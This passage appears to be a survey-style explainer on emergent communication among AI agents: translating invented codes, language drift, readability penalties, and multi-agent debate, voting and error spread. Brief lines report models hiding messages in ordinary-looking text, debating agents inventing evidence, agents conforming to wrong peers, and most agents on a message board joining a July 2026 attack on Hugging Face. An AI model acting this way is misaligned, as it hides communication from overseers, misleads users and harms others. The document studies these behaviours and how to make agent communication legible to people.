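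The comparison with untrained agents shows that the trained agents' messages contain something translatable, but it doesn't measure how much of the score comes from writing typical captions. A stricter control would score the same translations against captions of other pictures. The examples in the paper's appendix are convincing but not representative, because Levy and colleagues selected them from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores.

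### What pretraining on an invented language shows

Corpus transfer is a less direct test of how closely an invented language resembles a human one. Researchers train a language model on the agents' messages, then on a small amount of human text, and measure whether the first step helped. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. Yao and colleagues found that training first on two million invented symbols reduced it by an average of 24.6 percent across ten human languages.

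This improvement does not require the messages to have a meaning that people could read. When Yao and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each message, the method kept at least 80 percent of its benefit in both languages they tested, Romanian and Hebrew. Pretraining on meaningless sequences of matched brackets helped too. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, the agents described lists of arbitrary numbers, so their messages were not about anything for which Danish or Japanese has a word. Yet their best codes prepared a model for human languages better than a corpus of real Hindi did. (The Hindi corpus was an outlier with unusually low entropy, and the other human corpora remained well ahead.)

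Transfer to image captioning is better evidence about meaning, because it depends on how messages relate to pictures. When a captioning model had only 5,000 captioned photographs to learn from, pretraining it on invented captions raised its BLEU score from 14.1 to 15.3, while pretraining it on English captions raised the score to 18.5. Yao and colleagues also found that a code's benefit for Hebrew text had a correlation of 0.83 with how well the code translated into English, but only 0.003 with its topographic similarity. Corpus transfer is therefore useful for producing training data and comparing codes, but an engineer can't use it to find out what "7" means.

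### Probing and changing single symbols

If the agents' world is small, researchers can examine the symbols one at a time. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict the sender's situation from its message. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a probe identified the situation from learned symbols 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance and 100 percent for a code the researchers wrote. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) proposes an algorithm that looks for rules of meaning in the messages agents send in a simple Lewis game.

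A probe can find only the meanings that the tester thought of, and it cannot show whether the receiver uses them. The tester should therefore check for positive listening by changing one symbol at a time. If replacing "3" with "5" makes a robot turn left instead of right in every situation, the tester has good evidence about both symbols. For larger worlds, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) suggests showing a language model examples of messages and situations and asking it to describe the code. Like any other translation, its descriptions could be fluent but wrong, so they would need the same tests.

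### Building in readable messages

*Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024) warns that agents with a learned channel may never communicate about concepts from their environment. Designers can avoid much of the translation problem by training agents on human descriptions from the start. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

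In their own method, a hand-written program describes what each agent sees. In a game where agents hunt prey, it names the part of the agent's view that contains the prey: north, south, east, west or center. The agents learn to produce these descriptions as messages and to match descriptions with observations, while also learning to catch the prey. The training loss is a weighted sum,

L = β₁L(actions) + β₂L(value) + β₃L(describing) + β₄L(matching),

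and the weights adjust during training so that the agents learn all four tasks at about the same rate.

One approach, modeled on LangGround, lets agents send lists of numbers but penalizes the distance between each list and a language model's embedding of the correct description. A person can then look up the description with the nearest embedding. The numbers may still carry information that the description leaves out, and Toquebiau and colleagues consider such messages hard to interpret.

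It is unclear whether using a human-readable language makes agents perform worse. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* reports an efficiency penalty of about 50 percent for its preset code compared with the learned one, but Toquebiau and colleagues found that agents that learned a human-defined language outperformed those that invented their own on several tasks. Both results may be right, because a preset code does worse if it leaves out something important. Toquebiau and colleagues designed their language to describe exactly what mattered for each task, and learning it also helped the agents interpret what they saw.

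Toquebiau and colleagues also report that their agents worked better with new partners and were better able to interact with people. This makes sense, because a new partner that has learned the same descriptions already knows the code. People can also help shape a code while it develops. According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that people and language models together can produce more human-like vocabularies than language models alone. Even a code made of human words may not stay readable, though, because later training can shift the words' meanings, as it did with the color names.

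### Where a dictionary breaks down

A dictionary with one entry per symbol fails when a symbol's meaning depends on context. In Kottur and colleagues' question game, some agents used the same symbol differently in the first and second rounds. Averaging the divergence over both rounds might favor a vague phrase that is wrong in each. A translator should calculate the divergence separately for each context and write more than one entry for a symbol when the best phrases differ.

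Many codes also work only for the pair that invented them. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) trained vehicle-steering agents in 25 separate runs and tested all 600 ways of combining a sender from one run with a receiver from another. Each original pair communicated very well, but the mixed pairs could not understand each other, and no relabeling of the symbols came close to fixing this. Levy and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between the pictures their system translated well in one run and those it translated well in another. A designer will therefore probably need a new dictionary for every pair.

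Some messages have no good human equivalent. The steering code in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* carried about as much information about the goal's sector as about the direction to steer, so neither "the goal is in the north" nor "turn left" would translate it completely. Levy and colleagues grouped pictures by the message each one produced, and only 23 percent of messages had more than 90 percent of their pictures in a single broad category. A belief-based translator always returns its nearest phrase, even if that phrase is far off, so it should also show the divergence. If the best phrase is 0.66 bits away, as "okay" was from "7", it is better to show a few typical situations in which the agent sends the message.

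### Predicting the receiver's next act

A translation can be fluent and still tell a person nothing about what the agents will do. This matters for safety, because, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out, unreadable protocols make it harder to diagnose errors and detect malicious behavior. A tester can check for this directly:

1. Choose situations in which changing the message changes the receiver's action, since a person could otherwise predict the action without reading anything.
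2. Show a person the receiver's situation and the translated message, and ask what the receiver will do next.
3. Repeat this with other people who see no message, and with others who see the translation of a message from a different run.
4. Change the message while keeping the situation fixed, and ask for a new prediction.

The car in the earlier example brakes with probability 0.9 after one of two equally common messages and 0.1 after the other. A person can predict its action half the time without a message and 90 percent of the time with a perfect translation. If people are right 70 percent of the time with the translation being tested, they get half of the possible improvement. If they do just as well with translations from a different run, the translation didn't cause that improvement.

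Levy and colleagues suggest that future work try another test, translating a message into English and back and then checking whether the receiver can use the result. This would reveal lost detail but could miss a consistent mistake. If the translator swaps "left" and "right" in both directions, the receiver gets its original message back and acts correctly, but a person reading the English expects the opposite turn.

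The person should also say what the sender saw. In the shapes game, someone who reads "few sides" will correctly predict that the receiver pulls the "large" lever, but will think the target is a triangle. Finally, people should write their own messages for the system to translate into the code, then check whether the receiver does what they meant. Andreas and colleagues' translations worked less well in this direction for colors and birds. With belief matching, the agents identified the right color from translated human messages 73 percent of the time and the right bird 60 percent. A person who can follow the agents' messages to each other may therefore still be unable to instruct them reliably.

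## Keeping agents' natural language from drifting

A designer can avoid translating an invented code by starting with agents that already write English. But training them further for a task may cause language drift, in which their language departs from human usage, as happened with the color-naming agents.

### Why rewarding success is not enough

The scout and the carrier could match four messages with four sites in 24 ways, all of which earned the same reward. English words can also be reassigned without changing the reward. If both agents swap the meanings of "north" and "south", they still find every parcel, but a person listening in would go to the wrong bank. A reward for success alone gives agents no reason to return to human usage once they have drifted from it, and it often encourages the drift. An odd phrase that happens to work slightly better with the current partner becomes more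 likely, and the partner then adapts to it. Words like "the", which make a sentence grammatical but tell the partner little, tend to disappear.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency, as when one of the paper's agents described a camping scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Semantic drift is a change in what words mean. An agent in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), for example, came to write "punk" for "child". In pragmatic drift, the sentences are fluent and true, but the listening agent reads more into them than a person would. One of Lazaridou and colleagues' agents said "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both pictures in front of the listener, and the listener still picked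 the right one.

### The negotiation bots of 2017

The best-known case of drift comes from Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then practiced against a copy of the imitation model, with its own score as the reward. The researchers kept the copy fixed because updating both agents had led them away from human language. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four updates on the reward.

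The practiced agent averaged 7.1 points against the imitation model's 4.2. But against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the imitation model's 4.7, because it reached fewer deals. Harder bargaining may explain this just as well as a change in its language would.

In July 2017, Co.Design published an exchange between bots whose English had drifted, in which one wrote "to me" over and over. About two weeks later, news outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI system because it had invented its own language. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* includes a timeline of how the story grew. The researchers had changed the experiment so that the bots would keep to English. Dhruv Batra, one of the team, said that there had been "no reward to sticking to English language", as quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*. According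 to The Independent, the researchers made the change because they wanted bots that could talk to people, not out of fear. Stopping an experiment to change its settings is routine, and this one was never a product.

### Measuring drift in a translation game

Lee and colleagues designed a game in which they could measure drift directly. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates the English into German. Both first learned to translate using transcribed talks. They then trained together on image captions, and the first agent's reward depended on the probability the second agent assigned to the correct German. The reward did not score the English itself, but the researchers had a human English version of every caption for comparison. The table gives BLEU scores against human translations.

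| Training on captions | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward plus images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward plus fluency | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Task reward plus fluency and images | 24.75 | 28.08 |

With the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose. Most of that rise did not require drift, because training only the German translator had already brought the score to 22.37. Letting the English change as well added about 2 points to the German score and lowered the English score by nearly 15. One agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that had "child" in the human version, and its partner could still produce the German word for child.

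The fluency reward was the probability that a separate language model gave to the English message. It restored much of the grammar, but fluent messages could still leave out details. In one example, "an old man in a black jacket" became "an old man in a jacket", and the German version then left out the color too. The image reward came from a model that scores how well a sentence matches a picture. Adding it restored the color, and Lee and colleagues found no swapped words like "punk" when they used both rewards. The agents that stayed closest to English also translated best into German, so agents did not need to drift to succeed in this game.

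### A penalty for leaving the original model

A more general remedy is to penalize an agent for departing from the model it started as. Let π₀(m) be the probability that the original model gives to message m in some situation, π(m) the new probability, and R(m) the reward. Training then maximizes

E[R(m)] − β D(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over the agent's messages, D is the KL divergence, here with natural logarithms, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one message to another must not help, so R(m) − β log(π(m)/π₀(m)) has to be the same for every message. It follows that

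π(m) ∝ π₀(m) exp(R(m)/β).

Suppose an odd phrasing has an initial probability of 0.01 and its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative. With a penalty weight of β = 1, its odds rise from 1 in 99 by a factor of e, or 2.72, which brings its probability to 2.7 percent. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability becomes 99.6 percent. The phrasing appears in more than half of messages once its reward advantage exceeds β log 99, or about 4.6β. A designer therefore has to choose β in proportion to the differences in reward, and a weak penalty may have almost no effect.

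This penalty, unlike Lee and colleagues' fluency reward, takes the French sentence into account. The original model receives that sentence as input, so it gives "punk" a low probability when the sentence is about a child. A separate language model scores only how plausible the English is. The penalty also favors variety. A reward for probable text alone pushes an agent toward the most common words, and Lee and colleagues' agents overused common words and quotation marks when they had only the fluency reward.

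### What people could understand

Lazaridou and colleagues tested several remedies for drift with human listeners. The speaker first trained together with an artificial listener, which had to pick out the scene the speaker described from two similar cartoon scenes. The researchers then had people take the listener's place and collected 400 choices for each kind of speaker.

| How the speaker learned | Success with its partner | Success with people |
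|---|---|---|
| Game only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then the game | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then the game with a penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and the game together | 90% | 69% |
| Captions, then learning to choose among them | 83% | 86% |

The penalty made the speaker easier for people to understand, but they still understood it less well than a speaker that had never played the game. Only the method in the last row, called reranking, clearly improved on captions alone. It freezes the captioning model, draws 20 captions from it, and learns which to send by estimating how likely a listener is to pick the right scene. The agent cannot invent new grammar because it can only choose among these captions. But the captioning model doesn't see the other scene, so there may be no good caption to choose. Lazaridou and colleagues expect this to be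 a serious problem with more general language models.

Pragmatic drift can also occur with reranking. When the speaker could choose only among captions written by people, training more of both agents' networks together raised success with the partner from 88 to 96 percent but lowered success with people from 92 to 88 percent. Scores for grammar or accuracy would not reveal this small decline. Even with a penalty on the speaker's wording, the listener can still change how it interprets the words.

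Keeping the listener fixed prevents this, as in the negotiation experiment. When trained with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, the speaker with the penalty succeeded with people 75 percent of the time instead of 69. Success with this listener also predicted success with people, so it can be used as an easy check during training.

### Imitation and a variety of tasks

Mixing human text into training is simple, but it may fail late. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried it in the translation game, and the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human text more weight only delayed the collapse. Around the time of the collapse, the updates for the task and for the human text began to push the model's weights in opposite directions. A likely reason is that the human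 text came from talks while the task used captions, though Lu and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unclear.

An alternative, from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), separates learning the task from learning the language:

1. Start with an agent trained on human text, make a copy, and train the copy on the task.
2. Let the copy produce messages for many inputs.
3. Train the original agent to imitate those messages, then repeat from the copying step.

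Imitation tends to filter out irregular habits, for the same reason that iterated learning can make invented codes more compositional. The method avoided the collapse, but the resulting agents assigned human sentences a lower probability than agents that kept training on human text did. Lu and colleagues therefore added human text to the copy's training, which prevented the collapse and produced the highest English score of the methods they compared.

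Training agents on a greater variety of tasks can also keep the meanings of their words from drifting. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyzed a game in which an instructor sees one of two shapes and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Let p be the probability that the instructor names the right button and q the probability that the executor obeys. Training changes p at a rate of q − 1/2 and q at a rate of p − 1/2. If p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, the instructor is usually wrong, so the executor learns to disobey, and it does so faster than the instructor learns to name the right button. The agents end up with the meanings of "red" and "blue" swapped, which happens whenever p + q is less than 1.

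A second task can be added in which each shape requires the other button, with its own instructor but the same executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, they push the executor equally hard in opposite directions, one toward obeying and the other toward disobeying. The executor's initial understanding then decides the outcome, and Jacob and colleagues prove that the words keep their meanings as long as q starts above 1/2. The proof covers only these very simple agents.

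They also tested the idea in a strategy game where the instructor chose among 500 written commands. Executors trained under one set of rules often built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, because spearmen were slightly stronger. When paired with an instructor that had learned only from people, an executor trained under one set of rules won 48.4 percent of games, while one trained under three sets won 60.7 percent. Tripling the first executor's practice raised its win rate to 59.2 percent, so some of the benefit may come from more practice. But training under three sets of rules also made executors better at matching units to commands, and they put about a third less probability on the wrong units.

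### Codes that designers ask for

Language-model agents can change how they write even when their weights stay the same, as the frozen models did when they worked out a binary code. Before choosing a remedy, a designer needs to know whether someone asked for the code, the agents' circumstances made it useful, or training produced it.

Some exchanges that people can't read are ordinary language in a different encoding. In GibberLink, a 2025 demonstration, two voice agents on a phone call identified each other as AI and then switched from spoken English to electronic sounds. The developers had designed the switch, and the sounds carried ordinary text encoded with existing software, so anyone with that software could decode them.

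In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked language models that also accept pictures to invent new codes. The models had to identify one of ten images from a description. When told to invent a concise language, GPT-4o identified flags 89 percent of the time from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79 percent from descriptions in ordinary language. A receiver that hadn't been told about the code did 10 to 15 percentage points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on pictures of geometric shapes.

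GPT-4o also made up words when the only restriction was a limit of one word per description. It did so in up to 64 percent of descriptions, depending on the kind of picture, but almost never when it could use two words. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog", are easy for a person to understand.

### Shorthand under a tight budget

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) looks at longer joint tasks. One agent observed the symptoms of an imaginary alien while another looked up the treatment. Each team played 15 rounds and could send up to either 150 or 2,000 characters per round. Some teams could also talk between rounds without a limit.

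With a budget of 2,000 characters per round, teams of Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 kept to English and succeeded in 92.1 percent of rounds. With 150 characters and time to talk between rounds, they often developed shorthand. One GPT-5.4 team wrote "@L12gA" for a treatment that takes about 160 characters to describe in full, which is more than the budget for a round. Most rounds with the small budget still failed, and teams that could not talk between rounds generally failed. Teams of Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-32B developed no such code and never succeeded with 150 characters.

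Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to read these messages. Their main measure is the messages' perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. It averaged about 1,700 for teams with the small budget and time to talk, and 320 for teams with neither. But any string of abbreviations and numbers has a high perplexity, even one that a nurse or a pilot would understand at once. A test with human readers would be better evidence.

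New agents could also learn the codes. A new agent that replaced the observer did better the more earlier rounds it had seen, even without access to the discussions where the team had agreed on the code. Llama-3.3-70B learned some of Sonnet's shorthand this way. New agents also asked what symbols meant, such as by sending "P7?". A person who can see both the messages and the resulting actions could learn a code in the same way, and the discussions between rounds could be a partial dictionary if the designer keeps them.

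### Training and readability in current models

Evidence that reinforcement learning makes current models' text less readable comes mainly from their reasoning, the text that a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning, mixed languages and was hard to read. When training its successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. As in the translation game, the reward for correct answers did not depend on how the reasoning was written. But R1-Zero had no partner to adapt to, so this result does not show how far training would change messages between agents. Research that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite also found that badly specified rewards can lead language models to hide messages in ordinary-looking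 text, so readable text does not guarantee that people can see everything agents communicate.

If a tight budget causes the shorthand, a larger budget may be enough, and a penalty during training is the wrong remedy. If training is the cause, the designer can hold the partner fixed, add a penalty or vary the tasks. In either case, a tester can give the messages to a reader that has no history with the agents and compare its success with the partner's. The reader should not be another copy of the sender's model, because a copy may understand messages that other models and people cannot. When Carmeli and colleagues told agents to invent codes that outsiders could not follow, two copies of GPT-4o that had not shared their codes still identified up to 71 percent of flags, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Pairs of different models did about 30 points worse on average.

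## Running discussions among language-model agents without spreading errors

Agents may still pass mistakes to one another when everyone can read their messages. A group that agrees on the wrong dose of a medicine has failed, unlike a group in the naming games, where any name was correct once the agents had agreed on it. Before letting several language-model agents discuss a question, a designer should know how well they would answer it without talking.

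### What a discussion has to beat

The simplest alternative is a vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three agents is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If five agents are each right 70 percent of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 83.7 percent of the time. If everyone copies the first agent to speak, the group is right only 70 percent of the time, however large it is. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also remove the independence that makes a vote more accurate than a single agent.

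Discussion might help when agents' votes are split. Three independent agents all agree on 37 percent of questions, and when they do, they are right 93 percent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single agent.

### Debate compared with a vote

Multi-agent debate usually works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question and explains its reasoning without seeing the other answers.
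2. Each agent reads what the others wrote, and a prompt asks it to use their reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program takes a majority vote of the final answers.

Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that this procedure improved accuracy on arithmetic and reasoning problems. To measure what the discussion contributes, one has to compare the accuracy of the final vote with that of a vote on the answers from the first step.

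*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) made that comparison for ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Two rounds of debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on commonsense questions, in seven on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and in four on school mathematics. The largest fall was 12 percentage points, in a mixed group on MMLU. Many other changes were within the margin of error, and the group of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a point on every test.

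Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Such a switch can be reasonable. If an agent that is right 70 percent of the time learns that two equally reliable agents disagree with it, the chance that it is right falls to 30 percent. It should switch, although it will sometimes give up a correct answer. With only two possible answers, the switch doesn't change the result of the vote, because the other two agents already had a majority. The group does worse only when agents abandon a correct majority or, if there are more than two possible answers, when a three-way split ends in agreement on a wrong answer.

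Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran a larger comparison with groups of five identical agents on seven tests.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| One central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
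| One central agent combines the answers, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain that people attribute to debate. For Qwen, much of voting's lead comes from a single arithmetic test, where voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of open debate scored 76. Without that test, debate is marginally ahead for Qwen, at 73.4 percent to 73.2, while voting still leads by about 2.5 points for Llama. Two rounds of debate require 15 answers instead of five, so voting is preferable when the scores are tied.

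### Why talk might leave beliefs unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each agent draws its answer from an urn, like the learners in Lewis's game. The agent adds a ball for every answer it reads, right or wrong, including its own, whereas those learners add one only after a success.

Suppose each of five agents starts with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. On average, 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected share of right balls after one round is (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5) = 0.7, the same as before. If all five answers are right, the share rises to 0.8, and if only two are, it falls to 0.6. The share is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

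The majority vote can become less accurate even though the average belief does not. A lucky or unlucky round moves all five agents in the same direction, so they become more likely to be wrong together. In this example, the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7 to 82.6 percent after one round, or to 78.0 percent if the agents' initial beliefs have the weight of one ball instead of ten.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but it may fail when the agents use different language models or when identical agents are arranged in a ring or a line. More importantly, the agents in the proof count answers and never judge the reasons for them. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts, but it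 would also stay flat if good and bad arguments changed the same number of answers.

### What could make debate better than neutral

A debate does better than the urn model predicts if something in it favors the right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds to the model an agent's private critique of what it reads, and shows that training agents to make critiques that agree with the truth moves their beliefs toward it. A theorem by Hu and colleagues shows that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), the theorem treats answers as evidence about an underlying concept and assumes that at least one agent starts with a correct answer.

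*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to score debate. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the first vote is right on 70, a minority has the right answer on 15, and no agent has it on the other 15. If debate leads the group to the right answer on six of the questions where a minority had it and one where no agent did, but turns four of the 70 correct votes wrong, the group gets three more questions right than before. If debate turns eight wrong, the group gets one fewer right. A designer can measure each of these numbers separately, which is much more informative than final accuracy alone.

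Their own comparison gave debate and voting similar budgets, with each vote taken over 20 independent answers. Debate averaged 74.8 percent and voting 71.6 percent with Qwen3-4B, while with OLMo-3-7B the averages were 60.1 and 58.2 percent. Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from 60 moral reasoning questions, on which debate scored 50 percent and voting 30 percent. Excluding those questions reduces the lead from 3.2 points to 0.8. These results are evidence that debate can help, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

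Other comparisons with equal resources favor voting or a single agent. *PACE* (2026) cites a study by Ferreira and colleagues of 23 models and 5,500 runs, in which debate often tied with a majority vote or did worse. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who tested 260 configurations of agents that use tools and found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is consistent with the arithmetic of voting, because agents that divide up the steps of a task are not casting independent votes on one answer.

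Reading other agents' messages also leaves a model less room for its own reasoning. If it can process 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and four other agents each send it 500, it has 2,000 fewer to reason with. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses this trade-off to prove that agents that answer independently and then vote do at least as well as agents that debate on the same token budget. The proof leaves out any improvement from the content of the messages, so it shows how much a debate must gain from them to match voting.

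### Following the group

Conformity means changing an answer because others disagree, rather than because of their reasons. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark that measures it in groups of language-model agents. Wynn and colleagues' results show that conformity may vary with the size of the majority, the model and the prompt.

A correct agent was most likely to switch to a wrong answer when no other agent agreed with it, and became less likely to switch as more agents agreed. On school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, and Mistral, the weakest, both abandoned correct answers far less often than Llama did, so a model's strength alone doesn't predict how often it will do this.

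Wynn and colleagues told the agents to maximize a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but the agents still gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This suggests that sycophancy toward the others isn't the whole explanation. An agent trying to answer correctly may still treat agreement as evidence, which would be justified if the others had worked independently. To isolate conformity, a tester could show an agent the same arguments and vary only the number of agents said to support each answer.

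Peer pressure can also affect estimates that aren't simply right or wrong. In case studies from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated the probabilities of outcomes. In one case, peer criticism silenced a correct minority, and in another, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on a shared message board quickly joined their peers in the attack.

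### Arguments, endorsements and confidence

Persuasion works through the content of a message, so it can occur between just two agents. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the quality of an argument matters. They took correct and incorrect reasoning, removed every stated answer, and matched the two for length. They then gave the reasoning to a model choosing among the same candidate answers. In all four combinations of model and test, the model favored the right answer more after reading correct reasoning than after reading incorrect reasoning. The smallest average difference was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about seven.

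Endorsements changed answers too. When a model started with a wrong answer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a full correct response from another agent typically moved it about as much as two short messages endorsing the correct answer. On a set of MMLU questions, the full response moved it more than three such messages did. If endorsements of wrong answers are equally persuasive, a few agents repeating a mistake could outweigh one good argument.

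The evidence on confidence is less clear. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent stated a true answer calmly and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge model often chose the false answer. But the two messages differed in content as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

Stated confidence is useful to a group if agents state higher confidence when they are more likely to be right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to do this with a reward based on log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns −2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.9 at 0.6, so an agent does best by stating its true chance of being right. Zhu and colleagues prove that if agents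 give more weight to confident answers, and those answers are right more often, expected belief in the right answer rises. The same weighting would do harm if the agents who were wrong were overconfident.

Adding a confidence reward to training that otherwise rewarded agents only for being right helped by varying amounts. On school mathematics, Qwen's accuracy was 93.2 percent with the confidence reward and 89.3 percent without it, compared with 90.8 percent for a plain vote. On GPQA, Llama reached 35.2 percent with the reward and 35.0 percent without it, compared with 29.0 percent for the vote, so most of that gain came from something other than stated confidence.

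In competitive debate, two agents defend opposite answers before a judge. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested this with six pairs of models on the task of finding errors in other models' answers. For four pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better single agent on a measure that emphasizes finding every error. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. When the agents sought consensus instead, the stronger one often gave up a correct judgment to agree with the weaker.

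Chen and colleagues point out that competitive debate is cheap talk and has a babbling equilibrium, and they derive a ranking with collaborative debate best and competitive debate worst. However, their definitions use the worst equilibrium of competitive debate and the best equilibria of the other two, so a designer can learn little from the ranking about what to expect. They acknowledge that other researchers found settings where competitive debate did inform the judge, and models were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Chen and colleagues' experimental results are better evidence against competition than their ranking.

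### How an error travels

In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. If each agent introduces an error 5 percent of the time and nobody checks, the result contains an error 18.5 percent of the time with four agents and 40 percent of the time with ten. If a check after each step catches and corrects 80 percent of new errors, the four-agent figure falls to 3.9 percent. In one of the probability case studies, later agents in a chain turned weak evidence into a confident estimate because none of them had checked the evidence.

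*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). These fall into three categories, which are system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the task. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the categories' shares as 42, 37 and 21 percent, but from an analysis of only some 200 records, and *Maat* (2026) reports that the percentages have changed between revisions, so the categories are more useful than the exact shares. Many failures begin with unclear instructions, which discussion among the agents may not fix.

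A hub is a central agent that reads everyone's work. If n agents each handle one part of a task and make an error with probability p, and the hub catches a share d of the errors, the whole task fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If five agents each have an independent 5 percent chance of making an error, the chance that at least one error gets through is 22.6 percent without a central agent and 4.9 percent with one that catches 80 percent of errors. But a central agent can also pass its own mistakes to everyone. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the central agent combined answers instead of checking them against anything external, and those groups did worst.

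Published figures for how much groups of agents amplify errors are hard to compare, because they differ so widely that they must measure different things. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a hub, whereas *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives an amplification of 4.6 percent for independent agents. The 2025 paper also found that success leveled off at about 0.4 messages per reasoning turn. At that rate, groups with a hub succeeded 46.3 percent of the time and decentralized groups 47.7 percent, so the group's structure made little difference.

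In a fully connected group, an error can reach every agent in one round and then return to its source as apparent confirmation. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors like an infection. An error starts to spread if βρ > δ, where β is the rate at which it passes along a link, δ is the rate at which agents correct it, and ρ is the network's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly its links reinforce one another. For five agents with two-way links, ρ is 1.73 in a chain, 2 around a hub and 4 when every agent reads every other. If δ is 0.3, the error spreads once β exceeds 0.17 in the chain, 0.15 around the hub and 0.075 in the fully connected group. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because nothing feeds back, but an error can still travel to the end.

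In the accompanying experiments, errors quickly spread throughout groups that were highly connected or relied on a hub, and built up more slowly in decentralized ones. Designers should therefore consider which agents the others rely on, as well as how many links the group has.

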